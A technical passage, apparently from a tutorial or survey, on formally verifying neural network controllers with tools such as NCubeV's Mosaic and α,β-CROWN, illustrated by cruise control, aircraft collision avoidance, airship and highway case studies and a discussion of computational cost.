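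Rounding errors are more dangerous because they can affect soundness. nnenum checks whether a set is empty by solving a linear optimisation problem, and the proof assumes that the answer is exact. If the solver wrongly declares a set empty, the search misses every counterexample inside it. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extended the same enumeration to pairs of networks and found that such solvers tend to be unreliable when the set is very small. The paper's tool therefore discards a set only after a second solver, which calculates with exact fractions, confirms that it is empty.

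### Why the network has to be piecewise linear

The finite list and the small SMT problem both require the network to be affine on each region. Networks with max pooling, which returns the largest of several values, also have this property.

Mosaic can also check safety conditions that do not come from VerSAILLE. Teuber and colleagues suggested using it for barrier certificates represented by networks, because checking them also involves nonlinear conditions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) has since presented a separate algorithm for this task, based on a necessary and sufficient condition for ReLU certificates. The algorithm can prove a certificate correct or show that it is wrong.

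A network with x² as its activation function computes a polynomial. The filter could insert this polynomial in place of the affine function, but a linear verifier could not produce the regions, because the sets of outputs would be curved.

A sigmoid network is curved too. An engineer could enclose each sigmoid between linear bounds and still obtain sound proofs of safety. But if the verifier reported a counterexample, the filter could not check whether it was real, because there would be no exact affine function to replace the network.

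## Bound propagation and branch-and-bound as the search engine

Mosaic analyzes a network exactly, one linear piece at a time, but a large network can have too many pieces for this. The other main way to run the search uses approximation. In *bound propagation*, the verifier encloses every nonlinear step of the calculation between two linear functions and combines them into a guaranteed lower bound on the expression that has to be positive, such as p + Tv for the toy car. If this bound is positive on a whole box of states, every state in the box is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the box in two and tries again on each part, where the linear functions fit more closely. This splitting is called *branch-and-bound*, and α,β-CROWN combines it with bound propagation.

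### Two lines around each unit

Suppose the sum z that enters a ReLU unit lies between l and u. As in nnenum, the unit needs special treatment only if z can have either sign. In that case, Li and colleagues use

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line is the chord that joins the ends of the ReLU curve at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin, and its free slope is the α in the tool's name.

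The second toy network is v = −0.8·ReLU(p − 1), with T = 1 and p between 0 and 10. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound, tracks only a range for each quantity. The ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 9, so v lies between −7.2 and 0, and p + v is greater than −7.2. This bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, because it combines a car close to the wall with an output of −7.2, which the network produces only at p = 10.

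The linear bounds keep the connection between p and v. Here l = −1 and u = 9, so the upper line is 9(p − 1 + 1)/10, which gives ReLU(p − 1) ≤ 0.9p. Therefore

p + v ≥ p − 0.8 · 0.9p = 0.28p

This is positive for every p above 0, so the network is safe on the whole range.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's units with their lines, taking the lower line where a unit has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative, like the −0.8 above. It then inserts that layer's weights and moves to the layer before, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs. To find its minimum on a box, the verifier takes the lower end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for the others. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The values l and u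 for each unit come from the same procedure, with that unit treated as the output.

### Splitting the box

The example above is unusually favourable. With a factor of −k, the bound is (1 − 0.9k)p, which is positive exactly when k is below 10/9, the true limit. With a second unit, the first bound can fail even though the network is safe. Consider

v = −1.5·ReLU(p − 1) + ReLU(p − 2)

Up to p = 1 the car stands still. Beyond that, p + v falls to 0.5 at p = 2 and then rises again, so the network is safe. On the range from 0 to 10, the linear bound is

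p + v ≥ (α − 0.35)p − 2α

With α = 0 its minimum is −3.5, and with α = 1 it is −2. The best choice, α = 0.35, gives −0.7. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and since every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, a poor one makes the bound looser but never wrong. Even the best bound is still negative here, so the verifier has to split:

| Range of p | Best lower bound on p + v | Result |
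|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −0.7 | split |
| 5 to 10 | 2 | safe |
| 0 to 5 | −0.4 | split |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.75 | safe |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.1p | safe for p above 0 |

From 2.5 upwards both units are always on, so the bounds there are exact.

The point p = 0 needs separate treatment. α,β-CROWN works on boxes that include their edges, and the strict inequality p + v > 0 is false at p = 0, so splitting the box further would not prove it. An engineer could start the box at 0.01 and work out the remaining values by hand, since both networks return zero there. Li and colleagues face the same difficulty when they prove that a controller is stable, because their condition holds with no margin at the resting point. They use a small tolerance to handle it.

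With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. Li and colleagues usually multiply each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the lower bound and split the input with the largest product, rather than the one with the widest range. If the bound contains p + 0.25v, for example, and p has a range of 20 and v a range of 50, the products are 20 and 12.5, so the verifier splits p.

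Branch-and-bound can also split the range of a unit inside the network. In the example, a single split at p = 2, where the second unit switches on, would have been enough. The natural place to split a ReLU unit is zero, because the unit is linear on both sides. Curved functions have no such point, so Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compute good splitting points in advance, choosing those that minimise the area between the upper and lower lines, and store them in a table. Their method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, it raised the share of test cases verified from 4 to 60 per cent.

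α,β-CROWN usually looks for a counterexample by gradient descent before it computes any bounds. For the first toy network, v = −2·ReLU(p − 1), a search that starts above p = 1 moves up to p = 10, where p + v = −8. A search that starts below 1 moves towards 0 and finds nothing, so the tool tries many starting points at once. If no search finds a counterexample, the tool computes one set of bounds on the whole box. If those bounds don't prove the property, it starts splitting the box and also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. If time runs out before the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

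### Bounds for the plant and the monitor condition

The engineer writes the network, the plant's equations of motion and the safety condition as one calculation, and the verifier bounds every step in it. It bounds a square with a chord above and a tangent below, as in Mosaic. For a sine, which line is the upper bound and which is the lower depends on which way the curve bends. If the range includes both kinds of bend, α,β-CROWN uses two tangents. The tool also has bounds for division, roots, exponentials and logarithms.

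A product of two variables, such as the term va in the cruise control condition, has four linear bounds known as the *McCormick envelope*. If x lies between l₁ and u₁ and y between l₂ and u₂, then

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ and xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂
xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂ and xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

The first line follows from multiplying out (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, and the others follow in the same way. Suppose v lies between −30 and −20 and a between 40 and 60. At the midpoint, v = −25 and a = 50, the true product is −1,250 and the McCormick bounds are −1,300 and −1,200. Interval arithmetic gives only −1,800 and −800. The McCormick error at the midpoint of a box is a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 10 · 20/4 = 50, so halving both ranges reduces it to 12.5. Splitting therefore works for the plant as well as for the network.

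The invariant region is rarely a box, so the engineer encloses it in one and asks the verifier to prove that, for every state in the box, the state is outside the region or the action satisfies the monitor condition. Li and colleagues handle an "or" by bounding all its alternatives at once and accepting a box if at least one alternative holds throughout it. Each part of an "and" needs its own proof. A formula that mixes the two must first be rewritten as a list of "or" clauses that must all be true.

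α,β-CROWN therefore accepts both polynomials and nested conditions, unlike the linear verifiers compared earlier. The rewriting can be as expensive as it is for normalised queries, though, with 24 clauses for cruise control and possibly trillions for the aircraft conditions. An engineer can avoid the expansion by writing "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum, since α,β-CROWN supports both operations, but bounding them adds another approximation.

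### Exact pieces or approximate boxes

The approximation can prevent a proof even when the network is safe. Mosaic uses its exact filter to prove that the braking network from the previous section, a = 100 − 20·ReLU(−v/2 − 12.5 − p), is safe, but splitting into boxes does not prove it. At p = 12.5 and v = −50, the state is on the edge of the region, where only full braking is acceptable. At a slightly smaller gap and the same speed, the network brakes less than fully, which is acceptable only because the state is outside the region. However small the boxes are, one of them contains the edge state and some of these outside states, so that box is not entirely outside the region, and the network does not brake fully on all of it.

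In practice the engineer would loosen the condition. α,β-CROWN accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, so a = 100 would have to become something like a > 99.99 anyway. The search then finishes, but it proves a slightly weaker condition than the monitor's, so the safety proof has to hold under that weaker condition.

| | Mosaic, in NCubeV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ReLU | most common types, including sigmoid networks and transformers |
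| Conditions | polynomials | also trigonometric functions, exponentials and roots |
| And/or structure | any, divided up automatically | any, after rewriting |
| Condition true with zero margin | decides it | may return "unknown" |
| Unsafe network | lists every counterexample region | returns a counterexample |
| Hardware in published tests | laptop processor | server with a graphics processor |

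On ordinary linear queries, bound propagation is well ahead of nnenum, the linear verifier inside NCubeV. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked α,β-CROWN first and nnenum eleventh of thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and nnenum ran on an equally priced machine with 64 cores and no graphics card. The ranking is weak evidence about controllers with three or four inputs, because many of the benchmarks are image classifiers, one of them with 138 million parameters. The competition also doesn't reward tools for listing every unsafe region, which an engineer needs to decide where a fallback should take over when the network fails the check.

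### When the region is learned too

VerSAILLE needs an invariant region that somebody has proved. Where no such proof exists, a trained barrier certificate can supply the region. This second network is a *neural barrier function* h, positive or zero inside the region and negative outside. For a plant x′ = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller, h has to meet three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state
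2. h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state
3. ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −λh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some constant λ > 0

The left-hand side of the third condition is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Deep inside the region, h may fall quickly, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. The three conditions are the loop invariant conditions from the section on envelopes, with "h(x) ≥ 0" as J.

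The third condition also has the same form as the monitor check. The verifier has to prove, on a box around the region, that

h(x) < 0 or ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) + λh(x) ≥ 0

The new difficulty is the gradient ∇h. By the chain rule, it is a product of the network's weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions, which is then multiplied by the plant's equations. A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so earlier branch-and-bound methods handled only ReLU barriers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. It bounds each activation function and its slope with lines above and below, then uses McCormick bounds to multiply the layers together.

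A learned region makes failures harder to interpret. The second toy network is safe, but it fails with the region p ≥ 2 because it moves the car from 2 to 1.2 in one second. The first toy network fails with the region p > 0 and passes with 0 < p < 2. So a counterexample may mean the controller is unsafe, the region has the wrong shape, or both, and the engineer must decide which network to retrain. With a proved envelope, the region is fixed, so a counterexample always concerns the controller's action.

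The barrier condition also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With h(p) = p and λ = 2, the first toy network satisfies it, since −2·ReLU(p − 1) is never less than −2p. Under continuous control, the car would slow down as it approached p = 1 and never reach the wall. But if the controller runs once a second, the same network drives the car from 3 to −1.

A discrete-time version of the condition requires h to be non-negative again at the next control decision. This accounts for the delay but not for the motion between decisions. In the cruise control example, the car that brakes with a = 70 at close range is back inside the region after 0.1 seconds, but the cars have already collided by then. The dL proof behind VerSAILLE covers both the delay and the motion. A barrier proof for a real controller needs an extra argument for either one it leaves out.

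### How far barrier verification has come

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) used very small networks. For a car that steers at constant speed, the controller had 5 hidden units and the barrier had 10.

Vertovec and colleagues verified barriers with up to 512 hidden units. Their six test systems have two to four state variables and include an obstacle-avoiding drone and a pole-balancing cart. The method divides the state space into triangles, or higher-dimensional equivalents, instead of boxes. It replaces the plant's equations with a tangent at the centre of each triangle plus a guaranteed error range. If the bounds prove the condition throughout a triangle, that triangle needs no further checking. If they prove that the condition fails somewhere, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the triangle across its longest edge.

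The comparison was with dReal, a solver that earlier barrier tools relied on, applied to the same trained networks:

| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | ran out of time |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | ran out of time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result given |
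| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

All six proofs covered the whole state range. On a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card, the new method was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases dReal finished. The slowest case was one of the smaller networks, because its condition needed three million regions. The difficulty of the system can therefore matter more than the size of the barrier.

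None of these proofs involves a neural network controller, however. Four of the systems have no control input at all. For the other two, Vertovec and colleagues prove a *control barrier* condition, which replaces π(x) by the best action available. It shows that every state in the region has some safe action, as a usable envelope must. The condition then works as an envelope itself, allowing every action u that satisfies

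∇h(x)·f(x, u) + λh(x) ≥ 0

A network controller would still need its own check against this inequality.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to include the controller in the same calculation, and α,β-CROWN can construct the gradient automatically. They also provide an interface that accepts dReal scripts with one line changed. A common way to train a barrier or a similar certificate is to collect counterexamples and add them to the training data. *Certified training* instead uses the verifier's lower bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns to satisfy the condition with bounds the verifier can compute. The only speed figure they give is for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, where certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

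*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does without a separate check. Its training objective covers whole sets of states, so the barrier is valid by construction once training converges. The architectures it compares are small, with at most ten neurons per layer.

Barrier checks have also become a standard test for general verifiers. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network file combines the barrier, the controller and the plant, so a verifier has to prove two inequalities about a single network. A related benchmark on stability, described by Ladner and colleagues, replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a ReLU network trained to approximate them. This lets ReLU-only tools take part, but they prove a property of the approximation. Proving it for the quadrotor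 would also require a bound on the difference between the network and the equations.

Some systems with thousands of state variables can be certified because they are *monotone*, meaning that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable at the next step. Many traffic models have this property, since more cars on one road never mean fewer on the next. If high values are the dangerous ones, the barrier can be monotone too, and the worst state in any box is its top corner. One simulated step from that corner then replaces the bounds for the whole box. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) used this method to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. The competing methods either did not converge or ran out of memory.

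But a controller can make the system non-monotone. Above p = 1, the first toy network moves the car to 2 − p, which decreases as p increases, while the second moves it to 0.2p + 0.8, which increases with p. Alavi and colleagues point out that a larger monotone system can represent any system by separating the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it.

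## What the search found in four case studies

Four studies apply the full method, from a dL safety proof to an exhaustive search of a trained network with NCubeV. Teuber and colleagues published three of them in 2024, and Prebet and colleagues published the fourth, the highway study, in 2025.

| System | Network's output | Inputs covered by the search | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | an acceleration | gap from 0 to 100, relative velocity from −200 to 200 | 47 to 300 seconds |
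| Aircraft collision avoidance | one of nine pieces of advice to the pilot | height difference up to 8,000 feet, own vertical speed up to 100 feet per second, 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet | 0.28 to 5.45 hours per network |
| Airship steering | a steering command | flight in gusty wind near obstacles with a circumference of 40 | 4.1 hours |
| Highway driving | brake, idle or accelerate | two to five cars in one lane | 1.9 and 3.6 hours |

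This is a small body of evidence from one group of researchers. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, including Teuber, know of no other earlier attempt to combine a proof about a network with a separate proof about the physics around it (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, 2026). Another reason for the small number of studies, according to Teuber and colleagues, is that few available network controllers are safe for unlimited time.

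### Regions, crashes and frequencies

The number of counterexample regions NCubeV reports is a poor measure of how much of the input space is unsafe. NCubeV counts a region even if the network breaks the monitor condition in only part of it, and the count also depends on how finely the network's linear pieces divide the input space. The toy network v = −2·ReLU(p − 1) has a single counterexample region, from p = 1 to p = 10, yet it breaks the condition on 80 per cent of its range. A network with many more pieces could have thousands of counterexample regions that together cover one per cent.

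To count crashes, a researcher starts a simulator in a state from one of these regions, lets the network drive, and records whether the vehicle collides with something. The result depends on the simulated traffic or weather as well as on the network.

Neither number measures how often a network would break the condition or crash in use. Finding that out would also require knowing how often each state occurs on real trips, which none of the four studies measured.

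### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks for the cruise control example with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator. The smaller has two layers of 64 ReLU units and the larger has four. The search took 47 to 92 seconds for the smaller network and 87 to 300 seconds for the larger, depending on how closely the linear bounds followed the curves.

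The larger network was unsafe on about 3 per cent of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues then started simulations in the regions NCubeV had listed. In one simulation, the network makes a wrong decision when the gap is about 5 and closing at about 25, and the car crashes into the one in front. This is the state from the earlier table of verdicts, where the monitor accepts only braking harder than about 21.6.

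It is unclear which set of possible inputs the 3 per cent is a share of. The invariant region fills only 47 per cent of the box of gaps and velocities in the table. If the 3 per cent refers to the whole box, the network is unsafe in about 6 per cent of the invariant region.

The share of trips that include an unsafe action could be much lower or much higher. Teuber and colleagues observe that unsafe behaviour is most likely in states close to the edge of the invariant region. A network that keeps a generous distance would rarely enter those states, but a network rewarded for not falling behind could learn to drive near the edge all the time, and could then reach a counterexample on most trips.

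### Aircraft collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its original logic is a very large table of numbers, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Teuber and colleagues checked networks that give vertical advice, each with six layers of 45 ReLU units. Which network is used depends on the advice the pilot received last.

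The aim is to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. (The paper joins the two distances with "or", but two aircraft at the same height and ten miles apart are in no danger.)

Advice leaves the pilot some freedom, so the safety proof has to cover every flight path that complies with it. For example, "Climb at least 1,500 feet per minute" permits any faster climb, and it requires the pilot to change speed at a quarter of gravitational acceleration or more. Advice to "strengthen" a climb or descent requires at least a third of gravitational acceleration.

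Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier proof by Jeannin and others, who had also shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* describes a model in which the system repeatedly either keeps its current advice or issues new advice that passes a test. Advice passes only if the pilot could avoid a collision by following it from then on, with no further advice. The test also covers the last six seconds before the aircraft meet, which lie outside the searched range, because the pilot can keep following the last advice that passed.

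The search covered encounters in which the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies level:

| Previous advice | Result | Full search | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
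| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

An engineer who only needs to know whether a network is unsafe can stop at the first counterexample, which took about 2 to 83 minutes to find. The search spends the remaining hours completing the list. The network for "descend at least 1,500" has more than nine times as many regions as the one for "strengthen descent to at least 2,500", but this does not make it nine times as dangerous, for the reason given above.

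In one counterexample, the pilot has received advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later. Different advice would have avoided it.

A rough calculation with made-up starting values shows why such a reversal is dangerous. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and is at the same altitude as the intruder six seconds before they meet. If the pilot continues to climb, the aircraft passes 150 feet above the intruder. If the pilot reverses at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft takes about 4.7 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. By then it is back at its starting height, and it passes 33 feet below the intruder.

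Teuber and colleagues published one such example for each of the six unsafe networks. In five, the network reverses the pilot's direction. In the other, the network repeats its previous advice to descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more, and the aircraft still come too close. Six hand-picked examples don't show how common reversals are among the 113,874 regions.

### What "safe" covers for the aircraft

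The two safe verdicts do not cover "clear of conflict", the message that no advice is necessary. Teuber and colleagues excluded it, following Jeannin and others. The message prescribes neither a vertical speed nor an acceleration, so there is no particular flight path to test. The proof therefore guarantees that no actual advice from these two networks leads to a collision if the encounter starts inside the invariant region, but not that the networks issue advice in time. A network that always returned "clear of conflict" would pass the same check without preventing any collisions.

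The verdicts also depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues searched some encounters with a climbing or descending intruder, they found counterexamples for both networks. After "do not climb", one network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute that led to a near mid-air collision, and after "do not descend", the other advised a descent at least that fast, with the same result. The search was not exhaustive, so the total number of such states is unknown.

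The advice is also ambiguous when the intruder is climbing or descending. If the intruder climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, "climb at least 1,500" can mean 1,500 relative to the ground or 1,500 relative to the intruder, which is 2,500 relative to the ground. The two counterexamples use the second reading. Both readings agree when the intruder flies level, so the choice does not affect the results in the table.

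Two earlier papers on similar networks reached opposite conclusions. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) replaced the curved borders of the safe regions with straight lines so that a linear verifier could search for unsafe advice, and found thousands of counterexamples. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) computed all the ways an encounter could develop and proved that networks of this kind can be safe.

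These results are compatible because the proof assumes limits on how the aircraft move. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. The same network can therefore be safe in one model of flight and unsafe in another. The search by Teuber and colleagues is complete within its own model, so the regions in the table contain every counterexample in the searched range. The thousands of counterexamples from 2019 are individual points and don't show what the network does between them.

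ACAS Xu, a better-known set of networks, advises on turns instead of climbs and has long been a benchmark for verifiers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the benchmark's 186 checks, on networks with 300 units. Those checks are open-loop, so a network that passes all of them could still let the aircraft collide.

### Steering an airship in wind

In the airship study, a network has to steer around obstacles while gusts push it off course. Earlier research had treated this problem as a game in which the wind is an opponent. Teuber and colleagues turned that model into an ordinary dL model, proved it safe, and trained a network for 1.4 million steps with wind that changed at random. The network never crashed in a test of 30,000 steps, and the researchers expected the search to show that it was safe or nearly safe.

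NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The solver confirmed a real counterexample in only 72 regions and ran out of time before deciding others. The network is therefore certainly unsafe, but the unsafe part of the input space could be smaller than the area NCubeV listed.

The test missed the problem because the simulator drew each gust at random, with every strength equally likely. Random gusts mostly cancel out, while the unsafe actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts. Suppose each gust pushes the airship sideways by between −1 and 1 metre. After 100 gusts, the typical total is about 6 metres. The total exceeds 20 metres in about one in 2,000 such sequences, and a test of 30,000 steps contains only 300 separate sequences of that length. But 100 full-strength gusts in the same direction would push the airship 100 metres.

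The network had little opportunity to learn from such sequences either. Reinforcement learning rewards good results on average, and a crash that almost never happens in training barely affects the average. The dL proof, by contrast, covers every sequence of gusts within the limits, however unlikely, and the envelope permits only actions that are safe against all of them.

A longer test would not have helped much. Even if every step were an independent trial, 30,000 steps without a crash would only rule out a crash rate above one in 10,000 steps, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate could also differ between the simulator and real weather. Real wind can blow steadily from one side, so a sequence that is extremely rare among independent random gusts may be common outdoors.

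### Highway driving

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks for the highway model and searched both. They trained the first in the simulator's ordinary traffic and, after seeing the results, trained the second in traffic where cars often brake suddenly.

| | Trained in ordinary traffic | Trained with sudden braking |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs, ordinary traffic | 0 | not reported |
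| Crashes in 1,000 test runs, car in front brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Search time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

According to Prebet and colleagues' slides on the study, the network trained in ordinary traffic completed 1,000 test runs in such traffic without a crash before they started the search. It then crashed 538 times in the same traffic when the simulation began at inputs from the counterexample regions, and braking would have prevented all of these crashes.

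Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to a lack of variety in the simulator, in three respects.

The behaviour of the other cars matters most. The simulator drives them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations developed to study traffic jams. In this model, the car in front hardly ever makes an emergency stop, so the network was almost never exposed to one. In a further test, the car in front braked hard and the network's car had only the weaker brakes that the specification guarantees. The network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

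Training also did not cover the weaker brakes that the specification allows, because the car always braked at full force. The network therefore learned to rely on stopping distances that a real car might not achieve. The test with the braking car changed both conditions together, so the 996 crashes do not show how much each contributed.

Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts its trips from only a small subset of the states the specification allows. The 538 crashes support this, since those runs differed from the 1,000 clean ones only in their starting states.

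Prebet and colleagues corrected much of this for the other network. They started 80 per cent of training runs inside the invariant region and gave a car a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop at each control decision. They also simplified the problem by assuming that the network's car always has full brakes. This time, 1,000 test runs behind a braking car produced no crashes, but NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions crashed 4,852 times in ordinary traffic and 8,713 times behind a braking car. Of these crashes, 181 and 40 respectively happened even under full braking, because of a numerical error in the simulator.

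### Comparing the two highway networks

The two searches differ in too many ways for the table to show that the additional training made the network worse. The search of the network trained in ordinary traffic covered two cars, while the other covered up to five. The networks also differ in size, and so in how they divide the input space into regions.

The assumption about the brakes probably explains some of the difference in crashes too. Suppose a car approaches a stationary car at 30 metres per second. With a guaranteed braking deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the invariant region begins at a distance of 155 metres. If the network idles at 160 metres, this is a counterexample, because one second later the car is 130 metres away. But in ordinary simulated traffic the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it can still stop, needing only 95 metres, including the length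 of a car.

With guaranteed braking of 5, the region begins at 95 metres. If the network idles at 100 metres, the distance falls to 70 metres after one second, and a crash is certain. The counterexamples for the network trained with sudden braking therefore have no such reserve. In ordinary traffic, 44 per cent of simulations started from its regions ended in a crash, compared with 4 per cent for the other network.

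The simulations deliberately start where the network makes a mistake, so these percentages are not crash rates for actual driving. The clean test runs give a better estimate of a crash rate, but only for the simulator's mixture of trips. Even for that mixture, 1,000 runs without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

The counterexamples matter even if the network never drives itself into such states, because on a real road other cars also affect the state. A car that changes lanes can suddenly appear a short distance ahead, and the network then has to respond correctly in a state it might never have reached by its own driving. Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

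## How the cost grows and where it stops

NCubeV searched a cruise control network with 256 ReLU units in 87 seconds, but it needed 5.45 hours for a collision avoidance network with only 14 more units. Running time therefore depends only partly on the network's size. It also depends on the number of inputs, the number of atoms in the query, and whether the engineer wants a verdict or a complete list of counterexamples.

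### Four sources of cost

| Network | ReLU units | Inputs that vary | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, small | 128 | 2 | 47 to 92 s |
| Cruise control, large | 256 | 2 | 87 to 300 s |
| Collision avoidance | 270 | 3 | 0.28 to 5.45 h |
| Highway, trained in ordinary traffic | 512 | 4 | 3.6 h |
| Highway, trained with sudden braking | 32 | up to 10 | 1.9 h |

Checking the smallest network in this table took at least 70 times as long as checking the small cruise control network, even though the cruise control network has four times as many units. The search for the smallest network covered up to five cars, and each car adds a position and a speed.

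Among the collision avoidance networks, the two safe ones were by far the quickest to check. They had no counterexamples to list, which saves work, but their queries were also much simpler. Mosaic split them into fewer than 2,000 linear queries per network, compared with more than 12,000 for every other network. The study does not measure how much each factor contributed to the speed.

When the network was unsafe, stopping at the first counterexample shortened the search by a factor of 2.6 to 136. Stopping early isn't possible when the network is safe, because a proof has to cover the whole region.

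### The worst case

Even without polynomials, deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the proof to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

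A small network is enough to show how such a translation can work. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes the unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this unit returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. To rule out values in between, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. An input that makes all these expressions zero solves the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could quickly decide every query about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems, for which no fast method is known. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built on this idea, with up to 100 variables. The benchmark helps catch errors in verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

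For Mosaic, Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time of

O(2^(M + N + 2^I))

with M atoms, N ReLU units and I inputs. This is the product of three factors. The first, 2^M, counts the possible combinations of true and false atoms. The second, 2^N, counts the on/off patterns of the units, each of which may produce a counterexample region. The last, 2^(2^I), is the cost of checking one region's polynomial conditions with *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, a complete method for polynomial arithmetic whose running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

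The alternative is to give the whole problem to a solver for polynomial arithmetic. Each ReLU unit then adds a variable, and the bound becomes

O(2^(M + 2^(N + I)))

The largest collision avoidance query has 112 atoms, 270 units and 3 inputs. For this query, the exponent in Mosaic's bound is 112 + 270 + 8 = 390. The exponent in the other bound is about 10⁸², because it grows exponentially with N.

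Neither figure is an estimate of running time, and a search with 2³⁹⁰ steps would never finish. Mosaic finishes because most combinations of atoms are contradictory and most on/off patterns never occur. The number of patterns that can occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, far fewer than 2⁶⁴. With 12 inputs, the same 64 units can produce more than 4 trillion pieces. Later layers divide these pieces further.

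Additional inputs therefore increase the computation in two ways, by adding pieces and by making the polynomial check on each piece harder. The term 2^I in the formula is only 8 for the aircraft's three inputs, but it would be 512 for nine inputs, more than the number of units and atoms combined.

### General-purpose solvers

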